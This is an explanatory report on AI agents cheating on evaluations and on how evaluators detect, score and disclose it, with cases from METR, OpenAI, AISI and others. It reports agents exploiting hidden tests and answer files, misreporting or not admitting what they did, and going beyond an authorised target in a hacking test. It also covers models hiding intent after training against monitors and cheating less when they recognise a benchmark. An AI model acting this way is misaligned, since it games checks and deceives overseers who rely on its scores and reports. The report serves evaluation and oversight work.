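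Reviews can also uncover the evaluator's own mistakes. NIST reports that CAISI found it had accidentally left a Cybench solution in a configuration file that agents could read. CAISI also learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI allowed it.

CAISI has since contributed to a joint paper with AISI and others on building and testing such tools, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that evaluators compare an AI reviewer's labels with human ones on runs not used to write its instructions, and publish its error rates. Without that step, a reviewer's finding of no cheating is very weak evidence that none occurred.

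### Asking the agent

The easiest check is to ask the model whether it cheated, but the models AISI tested did not reliably admit it. They described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time, and sometimes presented a forbidden action as allowed. AISI notes that some of these answers may reflect genuine misunderstanding.

When Ghosh asked each agent for a final report on what it had changed and why, the agents named the special case in all 55 cheating runs. Without that request, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mentioned it in none of their 52 cheating runs, mostly because they wrote nothing to the user.

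An open question may be easier to answer honestly than an accusation. Writing a special case is also less serious than attacking a system outside the task. An evaluator loses almost nothing by asking for a report, and an admission is a good reason to look closer, though a denial is weak evidence of innocence.

A model's private reasoning is somewhat more informative. Ghosh cites earlier research in which a monitor caught 95% of runs with two common exploits when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it could not. But AISI found that models often did not reason about the cheating at all, and that some considered whether an action was cheating and then went ahead.

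Monitoring may also become less reliable if developers train against it. In research that Ghosh cites, too much training against a monitor taught the model to hide its intentions while it continued to cheat, which is a good reason to keep a benchmark's monitor out of training. Monitors also missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity, according to research that Kezendirane cites.

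### How many flags are correct?

Even an accurate detector can produce many false accusations if manipulation is uncommon. Leaving out inconclusive cases, BenchShield flagged 50 of 52 exploit runs (96.2%) and 3 of 40 honest runs on exposed tasks (7.5%). If agents manipulated 100 of 1,000 runs on exposed tasks, BenchShield would, at those rates, flag about 96 of the manipulated runs and 68 of the honest ones, so only about 59% of its flags would be correct.

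In general, if *p* is the share of runs with manipulation, the share of correct flags is 0.962*p* / (0.962*p* + 0.075(1 − *p*)).

| Share of runs with manipulation | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1% | 11% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 69%, as in BenchShield's collection | 97% |

The false-alarm rate is the weakest part of this calculation because it comes from only 40 runs. The true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 20%, so the 59% figure could be between roughly 35% and 80%.

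BenchShield returned no verdict on 8 of the 60 exploit runs and 10 of the 50 honest runs on exposed tasks. At those rates, about 193 of the 1,000 runs would have no verdict, and only about 13 of those would involve manipulation. Treating every inconclusive run as cheating would therefore mostly penalize honest runs.

### Should a flag void the score?

NIST suggests that evaluators find and discard cheated runs by hand when violations are rare, and add a judge that automatically fails such runs when violations are common. The base-rate calculation supports this advice, since flags are more often correct when manipulation is common. Still, if agents manipulated 30% of runs, about 15% of the runs the judge failed would be honest. These errors might also affect some models more than others, because one model's normal way of working may look more suspicious than another's.

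For a published comparison, it seems better to treat a flag as a request for human review. In the example with 100 manipulated runs, a person would read about 164 flagged runs instead of 1,000. Some reviews would be quick. If a record outside the sandbox shows that the agent opened a file of hidden answers, the reviewer mainly needs to confirm that the file was off limits and the record is reliable. A run flagged because of a model's interpretation of the code needs a closer reading.

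Evaluators should review flagged runs that passed before flagged runs that failed. Kirgis and colleagues advise checking whether the behaviour occurred in successful or failed runs, because cheating that almost always fails does little to inflate a score. Failed cheating may still reveal something about the model's safety, so evaluators should record it too.

Reviewers also need to read some runs that nobody flagged. If they read 100 randomly chosen unflagged passing runs and find no manipulation, the rate of manipulation among such runs is probably below about 3%, provided the reviewers would have recognised it.

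Once a person has confirmed that an agent manipulated a passing run, scoring that run zero is reasonable if the rules said so beforehand. Repeating the run with the agent's workaround blocked, as Anthropic did for some BrowseComp questions, gives a better estimate of ability. This matters most in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a zero could be mistaken for evidence that the agent lacks the capability.

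## What can a published score be trusted to show?

Once reviewers have identified the manipulated runs, an evaluator can report a second number beside the pass rate: the *solve rate*, the share of tasks that the grader accepted without manipulation. If *m* is the share of passes that involved manipulation, then

solve rate = pass rate × (1 − *m*).

In Dreadnode's baseline runs, which had no rule against cheating, the models passed 210 of 506 attempts, and 78 of those passes (37.1%) involved cheating. The pass rate was 41.5%, but the solve rate, which excludes passes that involved cheating, was 26.1%.

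### How cheating can reverse a ranking

If every model cheated in the same share of its passes, all the scores would shrink by the same factor and the ranking would stay the same. In practice the share varies widely. Kouremetis and colleagues give the following figures for two models, each of which attempted 23 tasks once under each prompt:

| | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All passes, no rule against cheating | 10 | 9 |
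| Honest passes, no rule | 2 | 7 |
| Honest passes, standard rule | 9 | 3 |
| Honest passes, severe rule | 7 | 9 |

With no rule, GPT-5.4 leads by pass rate, 43% to 39%, but trails by solve rate, 9% to 30%. It cheated in 80% of its passes, so even if it had passed all 23 tasks, cheating at the same rate would have left its solve rate at about 20%, still below 30%.

The reversal does follow from the scores, but it is weak evidence about which model is better at hacking. Scores vary by about four tasks between runs by chance, so the one-task lead is no evidence of a difference and the five-task deficit is only slight evidence. The order by honest passes also reverses under the standard rule, but returns to the original under the severe rule.

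The solve rate can understate capability, because it counts every pass that involved cheating as a failure, even if the model could have done the task without cheating. Dreadnode's blog calls it the honest measure of capability, which seems too strong. Claude Opus 4.8's solve rate rose from 35% (8 honest passes) with no rule to 87% (20 honest passes) under the standard rule, while its pass rate rose only from 83% to 87%.

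Across all 22 models, with the same number of attempts, honest passes rose from 132 with no rule to 174 under the severe rule. The increase of 42 is more than half the number of passes that had involved cheating. So when a model cheats often, its pass rate probably overstates its ability and its solve rate understates it. A new run under a clear rule, with the shortcut closed, is a better measure of ability than either rate.

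### METR's three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR faced a harder version of this problem in June 2026, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR reports a model's *time horizon*, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task the model is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert needs, regardless of how long the model takes.

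To calculate it, METR estimates the expert's time for each task, runs the agent six times on each one, and fits a curve that predicts success from task length. A formula that METR (2026) gives in a note on its modelling assumptions implies this curve:

chance of success on a task of length *t* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than *h*.

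The calculation needs a verdict on every run, and Sol cheated in many of them. In one task it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
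| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; the estimate is far outside the suite's reliable range |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The upper end of the last interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

The estimates are so far apart mainly because METR had few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite are 16 hours or longer. If β were 0.8, a model that succeeds on 45% of 16-hour tasks would have a horizon of about 12 hours, and one that succeeds on 90% would have a horizon of about 250 hours. With six runs on each of five tasks, that is roughly the difference between 14 and 27 successful runs. The real fit uses every task, but the results on a few long ones still strongly affect it. The lengths of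 those tasks are uncertain too. When METR (2026) released the current suite, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

Discarding the suspicious runs probably raises the model's score. Agents tend to cheat more when honest work is difficult, as Thaman's experiments showed, so the discarded runs likely include many that the model would otherwise have failed. Discarding runs also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

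The choice of method also determines Sol's rank. At 11.3 hours, it is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and below Claude Mythos Preview, which reached at least 16 hours. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. METR judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend.

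Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its tests, in a November update. Longer tasks should make an estimate depend less on a handful of runs. But they do not settle how to count a run in which the model cheated, and they may give the model more opportunities to cheat.

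### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

A score can also lose its meaning even if no agent tampers with the evaluation. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning the benchmark, one of which raises scores while the other lowers them.

The first is flawed tests, which make scores too low. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

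- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution did not need. One test imported a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so a working solution with a different name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
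- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

These percentages apply to tasks that were hard for o3, so they overstate the rate for the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of the 138 tasks is 82, or 16% of all 500. If those 82 were impossible and the rest were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best model had already reached 80.9%, so flawed tasks could have caused most of its remaining failures.

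The second reason is contamination, which makes scores too high. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models for memorized details of each task, over as many as 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID number. OpenAI does not estimate how many points contamination added to any model's score.

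The two problems also interact. A model that remembers the original fix may know a function name missing from the task description, and so pass a test that an equally good programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning referred to that parameter, which came from a later release of the software. When gains come from tasks like these, a higher score may mostly reflect better memory.

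Isolating the grader would have fixed neither problem, and moving to a newer benchmark did not help for long. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the successor, but in July OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its public tasks were broken. Human engineers found 249 broken tasks, while the automated review found 200.

The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 percentage points, so at least 10 points of the top score came from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete work. Others may reward a model that guesses or remembers an unstated requirement. Ability probably still improved a lot, but the score does not show by how much.

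OpenAI named no replacement. The Decoder notes that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding agent index in mid-June.

### What a wrong score costs

The harm from a wrong score depends on who uses it and whether it is too high or too low. The entries below are inferences from what each group uses scores for, because measured losses are hard to find.

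| User of the score | If the score is too high | If the score is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Company choosing a coding tool | It pays for an agent that fails on real work | It passes over a better or cheaper agent |
| Investor in an AI developer | It pays too much | It misses a good investment |
| Developer testing for dangerous capabilities | It delays a release or adds safeguards without need | It releases a dangerous model with too little protection |
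| Government testing for dangerous capabilities | It restricts a model that poses little risk | It learns of a danger too late |

Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) argues that every purchase based on SWE-bench Pro this year relied on defective data. The claim is true but probably overstates the damage. Buyers can try a tool on their own code and find out within weeks whether it works. Lasting harm is more likely for tools that a low score kept off the shortlist, because nobody tries them. Investors have fewer ways to check a tool, although they also see revenue and customers.

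Errors in safety tests are harder to correct than errors in other tests, because if a test underestimates a model's risk, nobody may notice until the model causes harm. OpenAI says that evaluation results inform its deployment decisions, and that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are arguments that a model is safe enough to release.

Counting a manipulated run as a failure is therefore cautious on a coding benchmark but not on a test of dangerous capabilities. METR's 11.3 hours is a sensible low estimate for someone considering using Sol to write software, but it would be poor evidence that Sol is too weak to be dangerous. METR did not use it that way, and concluded from other evidence that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

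### Is manipulation itself evidence of capability?

One could argue that cheating on a benchmark is itself evidence of capability. To learn about a hidden test suite through intermediate submissions, Sol had to understand how the grading worked, build an exploit and interpret the response. On a hacking test, cheating is even closer to the skill being tested. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July showed that they could attack real, defended systems, which is what a safety evaluator wants to know. A report that only gave those agents a zero would omit the most important result.

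The counterargument is that much cheating takes little skill. Most of the cheating in Dreadnode's baseline runs involved a web search, and o3 got its list of identifiers by copying a file. An exploit may also depend on a flaw that exists only in the test. For example, a customer's software project has no hidden answer file, so skill at finding one would not help the customer.

Both arguments seem right, but about different abilities. When a model manipulates a pipeline, the result shows that it can manipulate that particular pipeline, which may be easy or hard, but gives little evidence of whether it could do the task it avoided. The 270-hour figure combines the two abilities. The scale is based on how long people need to do each task honestly, but a person might need only half an hour to find the exploit for a 20-hour task. To measure the skill an exploit requires, an evaluator would have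 to estimate how long an expert would take to find it.

For most tests, an evaluator should give a manipulated run no credit for the assigned task, but should report what the agent did as a separate finding.

### What to publish beside a score

#### Two scores instead of one

The easiest improvement is to publish the pass rate and the solve rate together, so that readers can see how much of a score depends on disputed runs. Evaluators should also report how many runs they could not classify. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, and reviewers find manipulation in 10 of those passes and cannot classify another 5. The model's solve rate is then between 45% and 50%.

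Few developers did this in mid-2026. Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed published reports from seven developers. Four (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) described tests of hacking ability, but none reported checking those results for cheating. Anthropic did exclude cheated trials from Claude Opus 4.7's software engineering scores. METR normally publishes one figure, with cheating counted as failure, but it published all three figures for Sol because they differed so much.

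Some organisations measure misbehaviour in a separate test and publish the rate, as Gray Swan does for cheating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test that is modelled on the Hugging Face incident and gives a model a difficult or impossible task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. These rates are useful for comparing the two models, but a reader cannot use them to convert Astra's pass rate on another benchmark into a solve rate.

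A low rate of cheating on a benchmark may not mean that a model rarely cheats elsewhere. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a planted shortcut. The model took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which took only a couple of days, very tentative. If the result holds up, the absence of cheating on a recognisable benchmark is weaker evidence of how the same model behaves in ordinary use. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI had noticed and reported it, but warns that a successor with far fewer visible faults might have learned to evade detection.

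#### Logs and stated checks

If a report never mentions cheating, readers cannot tell whether the evaluator found none or did not look. One paragraph describing the evaluator's checks would fix this. For example, METR explains on its time horizons page that it uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and that staff also flag some by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and settle any changes to the scores. Giving the number of runs flagged and confirmed for each model would be even better.

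METR also publishes its analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can repeat the curve fitting and try other assumptions. They would also need the full transcript to check the verdict on a particular run. Transcripts can reveal private tasks, so they should be treated like private questions, which means letting independent reviewers see them now and publishing them once the tasks are retired.

#### Independent reruns

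An outside rerun can show how much a score depends on the developer's setup. OpenAI reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the same model scored 62.7% under the neutral harness that the ARC Prize Foundation uses for every provider. As with o1's two scores on SWE-bench Verified, both may be honest, but the lower one is fairer for comparisons with other companies' models.

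In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, takes the neutral approach of running all models with the same simple agent program. In doing so, it found several problems in the Harbor framework and contributed fixes. But a uniform setup cannot correct errors in the tasks themselves, and OpenAI considers 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks broken.

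Outside evaluators also depend on the companies for access. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published summary. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but also that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. That right is worth having in any such agreement, because readers can then at least tell which conclusions they have to take on trust.

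#### Versions and corrections

A score should be published with the benchmark version and the test date. METR labels its two task suites Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1 and keeps a dated list of changes. One entry, from March 2026, corrects METR's own mistake of including an extra penalty in the curve fitting, which had kept the method from finding the values that best matched the data. Anthropic's revised BrowseComp scores and OpenAI's two withdrawn recommendations are also good examples of public correction. An evaluator that never publishes a correction may be unusually careful, or it may not be checking for mistakes.

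Evaluators should also explain missing results. METR publishes an estimate only when it is confident in it, and in the spring it listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among recent models without one. The reason may simply be limited staff, but a reader who sees a blank cannot rule out a failed measurement. Publishing three unusable numbers for Sol, with an explanation, gave the public more information than a blank would have.

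#### Whether anybody has to do this

NIST encourages evaluators to analyse transcripts, look for cheating and share what they find, but this request is not binding. METR presents its disclosures as its own policy or as terms it negotiated with a company, and OpenAI ties its evaluations to its own safety framework. Neither cites a law or joint commitment that requires a developer to publish a solve rate, release logs or correct an old score. Wider rules on safety testing could contain such a duty, but readers cannot assume that anyone has checked a score published without these details. NIST also calls for evaluators to standardise their methods for finding and preventing cheating. This would have to come first, because a required solve rate would mean little if each evaluator defined cheating differently.
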